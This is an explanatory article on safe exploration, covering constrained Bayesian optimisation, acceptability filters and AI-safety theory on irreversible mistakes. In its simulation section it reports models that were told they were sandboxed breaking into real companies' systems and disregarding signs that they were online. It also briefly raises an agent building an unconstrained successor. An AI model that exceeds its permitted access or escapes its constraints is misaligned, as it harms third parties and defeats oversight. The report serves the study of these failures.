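# Safe exploration with learned acceptability constraints: filtering candidates before costly evaluation

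## Costly queries and a model of what is acceptable

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learning system choose its own experiments while keeping them within acceptable limits. Such a system might be a laboratory robot that picks the next recipe or a program that adjusts a drone's controller between flights. Some of its options are dangerous or forbidden, many more are useless, and nobody can list in advance which are which. One remedy is to train a second model to predict whether an option is acceptable, and to test only the options it predicts are acceptable.

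A *candidate* is any option the learner could try next, such as a machine setting, a molecule, an action or a question to put to a person. A *query* is one costly evaluation of a candidate. Queries may take money or time, wear down a machine or try a volunteer's patience, so the learner can make only a small number of them. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) calls a problem "expensive" when the learner can make between ten and a few thousand evaluations in total.

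### Choosing the next query

In active learning, the learner chooses which data to collect, so a few well-chosen queries can be as informative as many random ones. Bayesian optimisation is closely related but has the narrower aim of finding the single best candidate. Di Fiore, Nardelli and Mainini (2023), in *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization*, show that the two share one loop. The learner fits a fast statistical approximation of the unknown function to the results so far, uses it to score the untried candidates, queries the one with the highest score, and refits. Active learning aims to reduce the approximation's error over the whole range of candidates, whereas Bayesian optimisation needs accuracy only where it helps to find the best one. The terms are used loosely, though, and *From Brittle to Robust* (2026), a paper on optimisation in software engineering, uses "active learning"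 for a loop that returns the best example found.

Neither method could work without some assumption about the unknown function. If its value at one point revealed nothing about its value nearby, the task would be hopeless, as *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter with examples from physics, points out. The usual way to state the assumption is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A *kernel* k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two points vary together, and for typical kernels this falls off with distance. After some queries with results y, the GP gives every candidate x a mean μ(x), which is the model's estimate, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is its uncertainty:

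μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the kernel values between x and the points already queried, K holds the kernel values among those points, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The formulas assume that the function's mean is zero before any data. The updated mean is a weighted sum of past results. The updated variance is the variance before any data minus the reduction due to the queries. The results y do not appear in the second line, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends on which points the learner has queried, not on the results.

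The score that ranks candidates for the next query is the *acquisition function*. For active learning σ(x) alone can serve: the learner samples wherever the variance is largest, whatever the predicted value, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes. Bayesian optimisation has to weigh promise against ignorance, and the upper confidence bound is about the simplest score that does so:

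UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The number β sets how much weight the score gives to uncertainty. Suppose candidate A has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, and candidate B has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. With β = 2, the scores are 6 and 7, so the learner tries B, the candidate it has less information about. With β = 0.5, the scores are 5.25 and 4.75, so it tries A. As data accumulate, σ(x) shrinks and the score approaches μ(x), so the learner gradually shifts from exploring to exploiting without any change to the rule.

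Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that under this rule, for many common kernels, the total shortfall from the best available value grows more slowly than the number of queries, so the average shortfall per query tends to zero. Their theory also prescribes values for β. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, warn that these values can cause too much exploration in practice and note that most people now use a fixed β.

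### The filtered loop

Nothing in the upper confidence bound concerns acceptability. If anything the term βσ(x) makes matters worse, since it pulls the learner towards regions without data, and those are the regions where nobody has yet looked for trouble. A filtered learner therefore carries two models. Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, set out a version for chemistry, in which one model predicts the property that the chemist wants and the other predicts whether a candidate will yield a measurement at all. In a search for a drug molecule, one round might run like this:

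1. The learner proposes candidates from a library of molecules, and the first model gives each one a mean and an uncertainty for its potency.
2. The *acceptability model* gives each candidate a probability of meeting the *acceptability constraint*, the condition that makes it worth evaluating or safe to evaluate. Here the condition is that a chemist can actually make the molecule.
3. The *filter*, the rule that turns those probabilities into decisions, refuses some of the candidates. It may cut at a fixed probability, or fold the probability into the acquisition function.
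4. The learner queries the best-scoring candidate that remains. The chemist attempts the synthesis and, if it works, measures the potency.
5. Both models take in the outcome. If the synthesis failed, the query was a *violation*, and only the acceptability model has anything to learn from it.

After K queries with L violations, the acceptability model has K labels to learn from, but the potency model has only K − L measurements. Each violation therefore uses a query without adding data for the potency model, which the queries are meant to improve.

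The acceptability model is often a second GP. If each query also returns a number g(x) that must not fall below zero, and a GP for g has mean μ_g(x) and standard deviation σ_g(x), then the probability of acceptability is Φ(μ_g(x)/σ_g(x)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A predicted margin of 1 gives a probability of about 98% if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 69% if it is 2. When a query returns only yes or no, Hickman and colleagues use the GP to model a hidden score, then convert that score to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. The result has no exact formula, so they approximate it.

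### Kinds of constraint

How much a filter can do depends on the kind of constraint it has to learn. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints for engineers who optimise with costly simulations, and *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026) still relies on this classification. Several of the taxonomy's distinctions also apply to experiments of any kind.

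Constraints differ in whether anyone can tell in advance which candidates comply. The learner can check a cap on total spending by addition, so it needs no model to reject candidates that exceed the cap. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of minimising a function of log x, which is defined only for positive x. If the engineer states that requirement, the optimiser can check it beforehand. Otherwise the constraint is hidden, and the first sign of it is likely to be a crash. Many practical constraints fall between these two cases. The operator of a chemical process can know the critical temperature without knowing which controller settings will exceed it. Stenger and colleagues class such constraints as unknown, because only an experiment can show whether a candidate meets them, and these are the constraints that need a learned filter.

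Feedback may also be graded or yes/no. A simulator might report a toxicity level, or only whether the level passed some limit. This matters for safety because graded readings show the margin shrinking as the learner nears the boundary, whereas a yes/no label reveals the boundary only after the learner has crossed it. Some constraints give graded feedback on only one side of the limit. If a program must finish within ten seconds and the computer kills it at ten, a nine-second run shows how close the limit was, but a killed run does not show how far over it would have gone.

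Some constraints take a full query to check, while others can be checked partway through. If a synthesis fails, the laboratory does not have to run the biological test that would have followed. A simulation can calculate a quick warning flag first and stop if it is raised.

Finally, Kim and colleagues separate *feasibility constraints*, whose violation does little more than waste a query, from *safety constraints*, whose violation breaks equipment or hurts someone. They set a budget of safety failures, after which the run ends. In the strictest problems the budget is zero. The distinction is less sharp than the names suggest, because they also count the crash of an expensive simulation as a safety failure, though with a larger budget.

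In *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) grew thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide used for electrodes, while an optimiser chose the ruthenium supply, the temperature and the distance of an ozone nozzle. The constraint was feasibility, because at some settings the compound does not form and there is nothing to measure. This happened in one of the first five runs. The team gave that run the worst quality score seen so far, 13.1, and kept searching the full range of settings. Within 35 runs they had a film that scored 80.1, a record for strontium ruthenate films under tensile strain. They had also tried a classifier that predicts failures, but left it out of the real experiment because it slowed the search in simulation. A failure wasted only one run, so a filter was worth using only if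 it improved the search overall.

Robot experiments differ in whether they can tolerate failures. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a four-legged robot to jump in a setting where failure was "undesired but not catastrophic". They measured the height and electric current of successful jumps, but for failed jumps they recorded only the failure. Their GP used both kinds of data and estimated the constraint's limit, so nobody had to specify it. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft. Bad settings can cause serious damage to a quadrotor, so they required every flight to stay within its safety limits.

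When the query is a trial on a person, the constraint may be a matter of judgement. In *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), three non-disabled volunteers walked in a motorised leg exoskeleton while the learner varied four features of the gait, including step length and step duration. This is active learning because the aim was to map each wearer's preferences, not just to find a favourite. Wearers sorted gaits into ordered categories, and the lowest, for gaits that felt unsafe or uncomfortable, formed a "Region of Avoidance". An occasional bad gait was tolerable, so the filter could allow gaits whose acceptability was uncertain.

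| Case | What a query reveals about the constraint | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Film growth (Wakabayashi and colleagues) | Yes or no | One wasted run |
| Jumping robot (Marco and colleagues) | A number after success, a bare label after failure | A failed trial, perhaps a fall |
| Quadrotor (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | A noisy number | Possible lasting damage |
| Exoskeleton gait (Li and colleagues) | A graded human opinion | Discomfort or a feeling of danger |

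### Constrained and safe optimisation

The jumping robot and the quadrotor both involve tuning a controller under an unknown constraint, but they pose different mathematical problems. In *constrained optimisation*, only the setting x̂ that the learner recommends at the end must be acceptable, so the requirement is g(x̂) ≥ 0. In *safe optimisation*, every setting xₜ that the learner queries must be acceptable, so the requirement is g(xₜ) ≥ 0 for t = 1, 2, …, T. A problem that allows a limited number of failures lies between the two.

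Under the stricter requirement, the learner can no longer start anywhere and cross the boundary to find out where it lies, as a constrained learner may. It needs a *safe seed*, at least one candidate known to be safe before learning starts, and works outwards from there through a *safe set* of candidates that it certifies as safe using its model. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that their guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty, and covers only the best setting that the learner can reach safely from its starting point. If a better one lies beyond a stretch of unsafe settings, the method may never find it.

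Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune real hardware. They list 16 under safe exploration, 10 under unknown constraints and 5 under crash constraints, with some overlap. More than half, 57, used the method without any extension.

### Counting violations and measuring learning

A filter should reduce violations without slowing learning much, and these two effects need separate measures. Violations can be measured as a count or as a rate, which is the count divided by the number of queries, and a filter can lower the rate while raising the count. For example, a learner that commits 8 violations in 40 queries has a rate of 20%. If a cautious filter halves the rate but the learner then needs 120 queries to reach the same goal, the count rises to 12. The rate may be the fairer measure when violations waste laboratory time, but the count matters more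 when they break robots or injure people.

Researchers usually measure learning efficiency by *regret*, the gap between the best value available and the value found. Simple regret is that gap for the final recommendation. Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all queries, which suits a system that is in productive use while it learns. In a constrained problem, the best value available should be the best among acceptable candidates. Computing either kind of regret requires knowing the true optimum, which researchers know for artificial test functions but seldom for hardware, so experiments on real systems often report how many queries it took to reach a set goal.

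The filter can err in two ways. A *false acceptance* admits an unacceptable candidate, and a *false refusal* refuses an acceptable one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates are unacceptable, and the filter wrongly admits 10% of the unacceptable candidates and wrongly refuses 20% of the acceptable ones. It then admits 30 unacceptable candidates and 560 acceptable ones. Picking at random from these would cause a violation about 5% of the time, compared with 30% without the filter. The violation rate in use can be well above 5%, because the learner does not pick at random. An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty favours candidates far from past data, where the acceptability model has the least evidence.

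False refusals are also harder to detect than false acceptances. When the learner queries a candidate that the filter wrongly accepted, it observes the violation and uses it to correct the model. The learner never queries a wrongly refused candidate, so it never receives the label that would reveal the error. Researchers can count false refusals in a benchmark where they already have every label, but in a live experiment they would have to query candidates that the filter refused.

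## The safe-exploration problem in AI safety

A filter that refused every doubtful candidate would prevent violations, but it would also stop the learner from learning, because a learner must sometimes try candidates whose outcomes it cannot predict. AI safety researchers mostly study this problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner, called an agent, repeatedly observes its situation (the *state*), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Every action in the real world is a query, and a bad one can waste a run and also change which states the agent can reach afterwards.

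### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents with machine learning systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with quicker ways to mop but, in the version retold in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), should not push the mop into an electrical outlet.

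The exploration methods then in common use took no account of danger, even though a mistake that only loses a life in a video game could crash a robot helicopter. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action a small fraction of the time. R-max assumes unexplored actions are good until it has tried them, the same optimism behind the upper confidence bound. Amodei and colleagues suspected that more sophisticated methods could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows one bad plan can do more damage than one that acts at random.

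"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that an agent can often avoid danger because recognizing a risky option can take very little knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer. Engineers already hard-coded such knowledge. For example, a helicopter's software could override the learned policy and gain altitude whenever the helicopter got too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but they probably cannot do that for an agent that runs a power grid.

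Amodei and colleagues sorted existing research into six remedies. The agent can optimise a risk-sensitive criterion, such as its worst-case reward instead of its average. It can start from expert demonstrations, which reduces the exploration it needs. It can explore in simulation. It can explore freely within limits where even the worst action is recoverable, as a quadrotor can when it flies high enough for someone to rescue it. It can check each action against a trusted policy, so that a quadrotor, for example, dives only if that policy could still pull out in time. Finally, it can ask a human before acting, but the human may face too many requests or have too little time to judge them. This is one reason to train a model that imitates the human's refusals.

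*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for a set of toy environments with varied pitfalls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, included safe exploration among its problems. It defines the aim as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation, which safe optimisation also requires.

### Heaven or Hell

The tiger example works because the learner already knows a little about tigers. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that knows nothing, in a thought experiment they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The difficulty rests on four premises:

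1. The agent can find out what an action does only by taking it.
2. Nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the two actions.
3. The choice is final, so the agent stays in whichever state it enters.
4. The agent has to take one of the two actions.

Suppose Heaven pays 1 per step and Hell pays 0, and the agent has T steps, the first of which it spends on choosing. Let p be the probability that it takes action 1. Its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) if action 1 leads to Heaven, and p(T − 1) if action 2 does. These sum to T − 1, so the regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two worlds. Learning theorists usually want *sublinear* regret, whose average per step tends to zero. Here, even the best strategy has a worst-case average that approaches one half as T grows. A better algorithm would not help, because the only informative data arrive after the choice. *Learning When Not to Learn*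 (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives a harsher version, in which one action has unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward, so the regret from a wrong choice is also unbounded.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone resets it at regular intervals. These assumptions suit a game or a laboratory, but not a self-driving car, which cannot undo a fatal crash. Plaut and colleagues point out that a less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only against the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

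Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even the lenient standard of asymptotic optimality can ruin an agent. An agent meets this standard if it eventually acts optimally, from whatever situation it is then in, in every environment that a computer program could describe. Such an agent can never rule out that one more try of some course of action would bring maximal reward forever, because some program describes a world that matches the real one up to that try. It therefore has to keep trying everything. If one course of action carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and over unlimited time it falls to zero. The agent can escape destruction only by losing any opportunity to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent would mean a severe loss of abilities.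 The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

The result concerns infinite time, so it gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes. An agent can also avoid the disaster by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always yields a reward of 0.5, while another starts to yield 1 at some unknown time, or never. An agent that maximises expected reward tries the uncertain action early. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the probability that the action will never yield a reward at 102/103 and stops exploring for good. This protects it from any harm that further tries might have caused, but it will miss the higher reward if the action does start to yield one.

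### Assumptions that break the deadlock

The most direct solution is for the designers to tell the agent exactly which actions are catastrophic. It then has nothing left to learn about safety, but the designers must know those actions themselves. Less precise prior knowledge can be wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a bandit problem, where an agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options. An ordinary choice gives a reward of 0 or 1, but in a risky world one attractive option sometimes gives −1,000. If it did so 1% of the time, each choice of it would lose about 10 on average. Agents that started out wrongly believing the world was mostly safe kept choosing that option and had high rates of catastrophe. An agent that allowed for a range of probabilities, instead of committing to one, did much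 better. In a relatively safe world, however, its caution led to substantially more regret than the other agents incurred.

An agent with a safe fallback doesn't have to gamble. The fallback, or *backup policy*, is a known safe behaviour that replaces a refused action, and the simplest one is to do nothing. An agent that only ever uses its fallback avoids disaster but never discovers better actions. Liaw and Plaut describe a line of research that allows more exploration by assuming that the fallback meets the constraint with a known margin and that no single breach exceeds some limit. Suppose the constraint caps the average cost, the fallback stays 1 unit under the cap, and the worst action exceeds it by 9. The agent can then take any action on one step in ten and still meet the constraint on average. This is little use if a single breach is fatal. Some systems, such as a helicopter in flight,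 also have no safe way to do nothing.

An agent can learn about an action from a mentor without taking it. This takes the mentor's time, and the agent is only as safe as the mentor's advice.

Similarity lets the agent reuse advice in new situations. Plaut and colleagues call their version local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action in that state. They assume that, for any two states s and s′,

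|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

The left side is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent, in state s, follows the advice that the mentor gave for state s′. The right side is the distance between the states times a constant L. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.5, following that advice changes the probability by at most 5 percentage points. Choosing a kernel for a GP method involves a related assumption.

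The weakness of judging risk by similarity is that the measure of distance has to track risk. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would misjudge it. Similarity alone also doesn't help in Heaven or Hell, because the agent has no earlier experience to draw on.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that even a mentor and local generalisation together are not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Given that further condition, the agent can become safe while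 asking less and less often. The method runs as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on some of the mentor's answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. It occasionally asks anyway, to give the learning algorithm more data.

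The distance check is a filter, although a crude one. It refuses actions for being unfamiliar, not for being harmful.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's guarantee is stricter than sublinear regret. It requires the agent's total chance of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to approach the mentor's as the planned run gets longer. The total matters because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to ordinary reward. They compare the agent and the mentor each on its own path, so an agent that falls into Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven gets the full penalty.

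Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, that formula gives about 32,000 requests when n = 1, but about 530,000 when n = 10. In the second case, the agent asks for help on more than half of all steps, so it is far from self-sufficient, and real problems often have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial data set could reduce the number of requests. They also acknowledge that the method is not ready for practical use and that it needs what amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has.

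### Abstaining without a mentor

There may not be enough people to supervise every deployed system, so Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option to abstain. In each round, the agent receives an input x drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It can abstain, which is safe and gives a reward of exactly 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The agent knows that the reward for committing is positive at the origin, which represents familiar conditions. This reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so nearby inputs have similar rewards.

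They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin. However, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret if every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T from the origin, because committing even once might lose about LT, while always abstaining might forgo a total reward of T.

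Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, divides it into small cubes and always abstains outside it. Inside, it commits unless the average reward observed in a cube, plus an allowance for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero. It therefore lets doubtful inputs through inside the region. It can afford to, because smoothness limits the damage. With T = 500,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 13, so no commitment inside the region costs much more than that. Expected regret grows no faster than

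(L + s²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where s² measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside it.

Liaw and Plaut illustrated this with one-dimensional simulations in which committing on input x gave a reward of 1 − |x|, so the agent should commit only near the origin. When inputs followed a normal distribution, a standard algorithm without such caution also did well, because extreme inputs were rare. When inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, the standard algorithm's regret was enormous, but the cautious one learned where to commit. However, the cautious agent would never commit on the roughly 5% of Cauchy inputs that lie more than 13 from the origin, even if committing were always beneficial.

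The guarantee requires the agent to know L and the noise level in advance. More importantly, the model includes no irreparable errors. Any fixed loss becomes acceptable if the run is long enough, which is not true of a fatal accident.

### Golden handcuffs

Distances are hard to define in an open-ended environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses precedent instead. Its idealised agent avoids, with high probability, causing events of limited complexity that have never happened before, and still performs at least as well as a mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design and proves how fast the agent catches up with its mentors.

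Their agent weighs all computable models of its environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models can also predict a reward of −L, a large loss that never actually occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent considers such a loss unlikely as long as conditions stay familiar. When something new happens, past data cannot rule out the models in which that event brings a permanent loss. If those models have a combined probability of p, the agent's expected value is at most

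(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of permanent loss is enough to trigger a takeover. The agent also explores by handing control to a mentor at random times, less often as it gains experience.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, this agent's prospects approach or exceed those of the best mentor starting from the same position. That alone would not make the agent safe, since an agent already in Hell can match a mentor who starts there too. Safety comes from a second theorem, which shows that the agent's own optimising policy never causes an event before a mentor has caused it, provided that L ≥ 2^(K+C). Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a fixed constant.

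Nobody has to write down what counts as a catastrophe, which is an advantage over a hand-coded constraint. But each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the required L, so 100 extra bits multiply it by about 10³⁰. The bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors grows roughly with L², so protecting against complicated events can make the performance guarantee nearly meaningless on any realistic timescale.

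No computer can run the exact agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty, so it may never achieve results that its mentors could not. The mentors must never cause the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

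### Exploring in simulation

Simulation makes mistakes reversible, because the operator can restart the program after a crash. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation. They suggested that an agent could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell similarly argue that a sufficiently general agent trained in a laboratory will inevitably meet new situations once it is deployed. The agent then relies on what it learned in simulation as prior knowledge, which can be wrong wherever the simulator is inaccurate.

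The agent's actions must also stay inside the simulation. Operators can allow reckless behaviour there because it harms nobody, but if the confinement fails, the same behaviour becomes queries on real systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that models told they were in a simulation without internet access had broken into real companies' systems, because a misconfiguration had left the models online. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they had reached the real internet.

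## Combining predicted acceptability with the choice of query

When a violation only wastes a query, as a failed synthesis does, the learner can tolerate some violations if they help it find a good candidate in fewer queries.

The acquisition function gives each candidate x a score α(x), and the acceptability model gives it a probability P(x) of being acceptable. Researchers have proposed several rules for combining the two numbers, and these rules can choose very different candidates even when the models are identical.

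### From pass/fail records to a probability

Several kinds of classifier can estimate P(x) from a record of passes and failures. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, list logistic regression, random forests and neural networks alongside the GP classifier, which passes a hidden score h(x) through an S-shaped function s to get a probability of passing, s(h(x)). Since nobody observes the scores, the model has to infer them:

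1. Past queries show which scores are plausible. The likelihood of a set of scores is the product of s(h(xᵢ)) over the queries that passed and 1 − s(h(xᵢ)) over the queries that failed.
2. The GP prior and the likelihood together give an updated distribution over the scores, which the software approximates with a Gaussian that has mean m(x) and variance v(x) at each candidate.
3. Averaging s over that Gaussian gives P(x).

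If s is the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, the average in step 3 has a simple form:

P(x) = Φ( m(x) / √(1 + v(x)) )

Suppose two candidates both have a mean score of 1.5. If the variance is 0.25, because the learner has already queried similar candidates, P is 0.91. If the variance is 4, P is 0.75. If the prior mean is zero, P is 0.5 for candidates far from all past queries. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that the learner has no evidence, or that it has plenty of evenly balanced evidence.

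P can also combine uncertainty about a candidate with randomness in its outcome. For example, P might be 0.6 both for a synthesis known to work six times in ten and for one that nobody has tried. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, separate the two in the example of a company designing a low-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers must like. Their model estimates the share of customers who would like each recipe, and the company chooses how confident it must be that the share reaches 95%. Testing a recipe on more people reduces the uncertainty about this share but doesn't change the share itself.

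### Weighting improvement by acceptability

The early methods build on *expected improvement* (EI), an acquisition function that estimates how much a query will improve on the best value so far, f*. The improvement from querying x is f(x) − f* when that difference is positive and 0 otherwise, and EI(x) is its average under the GP.

Schonlau, Jones and Welch had adapted expected improvement in 1998 to constraints that a simulation reports as numbers with known limits. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, allowed constraints of any form, with one GP for the objective and a GP classifier for the constraint. They score a query by how much it would reduce the improvement still to be had elsewhere:

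score(x) = ∫ [EI(x′) − EI(x′ | x)] P(x′) dx′

EI(x′ | x) is the improvement the learner would still expect at x′ after querying x, and P(x′) gives more weight to points that are likely to be acceptable. The query x itself does not have to be acceptable. In one example, where the constraint ruled out inputs between 2 and 4, the best next query was 3.75, because querying there would give the most information about the permitted values nearby. Gramacy and Lee also used the method to calibrate a simulator of American health insurance that had six adjustable settings, using 550 runs in all.

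This approach depends on getting a value for the objective even when a query violates the constraint. The insurance simulator did return one, but a molecule's potency can't be measured if nobody has managed to make the molecule.

A simpler rule became the standard. Gelbart and colleagues, who credit a 2013 thesis by Snoek, and Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, multiply expected improvement by the probability of acceptability. The reasoning is short. An unacceptable candidate can't become the new best, so its improvement is zero. If the models treat value and acceptability as independent, the average improvement is

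P(x) · EI(x) + (1 − P(x)) · 0 = P(x) · EI(x)

Counting a violation as zero improvement ignores any harm beyond the lost chance of improvement, so the rule does not specifically penalize violations. A candidate with a 10% chance of being acceptable and an expected improvement of 10 if acceptable ties with a candidate that is certain to be acceptable and has an expected improvement of 1. A learner that keeps choosing candidates like the first will, on average, waste nine queries in ten on violations.

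Gardner and colleagues saw many violations in practice. They tuned a fast approximate search method on eight data sets, looking for the fastest settings that did not reduce accuracy, in 10 runs of 100 queries each. On average, the weighted rule found faster settings than random sampling on all eight, but it had a higher violation rate on six, though by only a percentage point on one of those. On a set of face images, 89% of its queries were violations, against 70% for random sampling, while its final speed-up was 3.33 times against 2.61. The fastest settings tended to lie at the edge of what was acceptable, so the learner kept querying there. These violations were still informative, because each one measured how far accuracy had fallen.

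Pass/fail constraints provide less information. Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search*, give the example of a neural network that runs out of memory during training. The crash reveals neither how much memory the network needed nor how accurate it would have been. They found almost no earlier work on this case. Interest has grown since, and *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2026) treats crashes as an intrinsic part of the search for model deployment settings.

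Another problem with weighted expected improvement is that it needs an acceptable candidate to improve on. Until the learner finds one, Gelbart and colleagues ignore the objective and query the candidate with the highest P. If that candidate fails, P falls in the region around it and the learner tries somewhere else. Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* that when acceptable regions are small and irregular, a learner may use much of its evaluation budget finding its first acceptable candidate.

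Sometimes the learner can check the constraint and the objective separately. The cookie company can calculate calories cheaply and should not pay for a taste test of a recipe that has too many. But if the learner chooses between the two checks by expected improvement, it never explores a new region, because neither check alone can establish a new best while the result of the other is uncertain. Gelbart and colleagues avoid this by first choosing the candidate with the weighted rule, then choosing the check with the most expected information per unit of cost. Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, extend the idea to problems with many constraints, of which only a few affect where the optimum lies, so that the learner can skip checks that hardly matter.

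### Three rules and a worked example

Amini, Vannieuwenhuyse and Morales-Hernández (2024), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed 48 articles and divided the methods into "implicit" ones, which build the constraint into the acquisition function, and "explicit" ones, which apply an ordinary acquisition function inside the region that the model predicts is acceptable. Hickman and colleagues compared both approaches, along with a rule that shifts between the two numbers as violations accumulate:

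- Weighting: maximise α(x) · P(x).
- Hard filter: maximise α(x) subject to P(x) ≥ t.
- Interpolation: maximise (1 − cᵗ) · α(x) + cᵗ · P(x), where c is the share of queries so far that were violations.

Weighting α by P makes sense only if α is never negative. Expected improvement is never negative, but an upper confidence bound can be, and multiplying a score of −1 by a probability of 0.1 would raise it to −0.1. Interpolation needs α and P to be on similar scales, or one will dominate the other. A hard filter avoids both problems because it never combines the two numbers, but it selects nothing when no candidate reaches the threshold.

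Suppose the learner has three candidates. A has α = 0.90 and P = 0.25, B has α = 0.70 and P = 0.60, and C has α = 0.50 and P = 0.95. For interpolation, suppose half the queries so far were violations.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.225 | 0.420 | 0.475 | C |
| Weighting, P capped at 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.350 | 0.250 | B |
| Filter, t = 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.500 | A |
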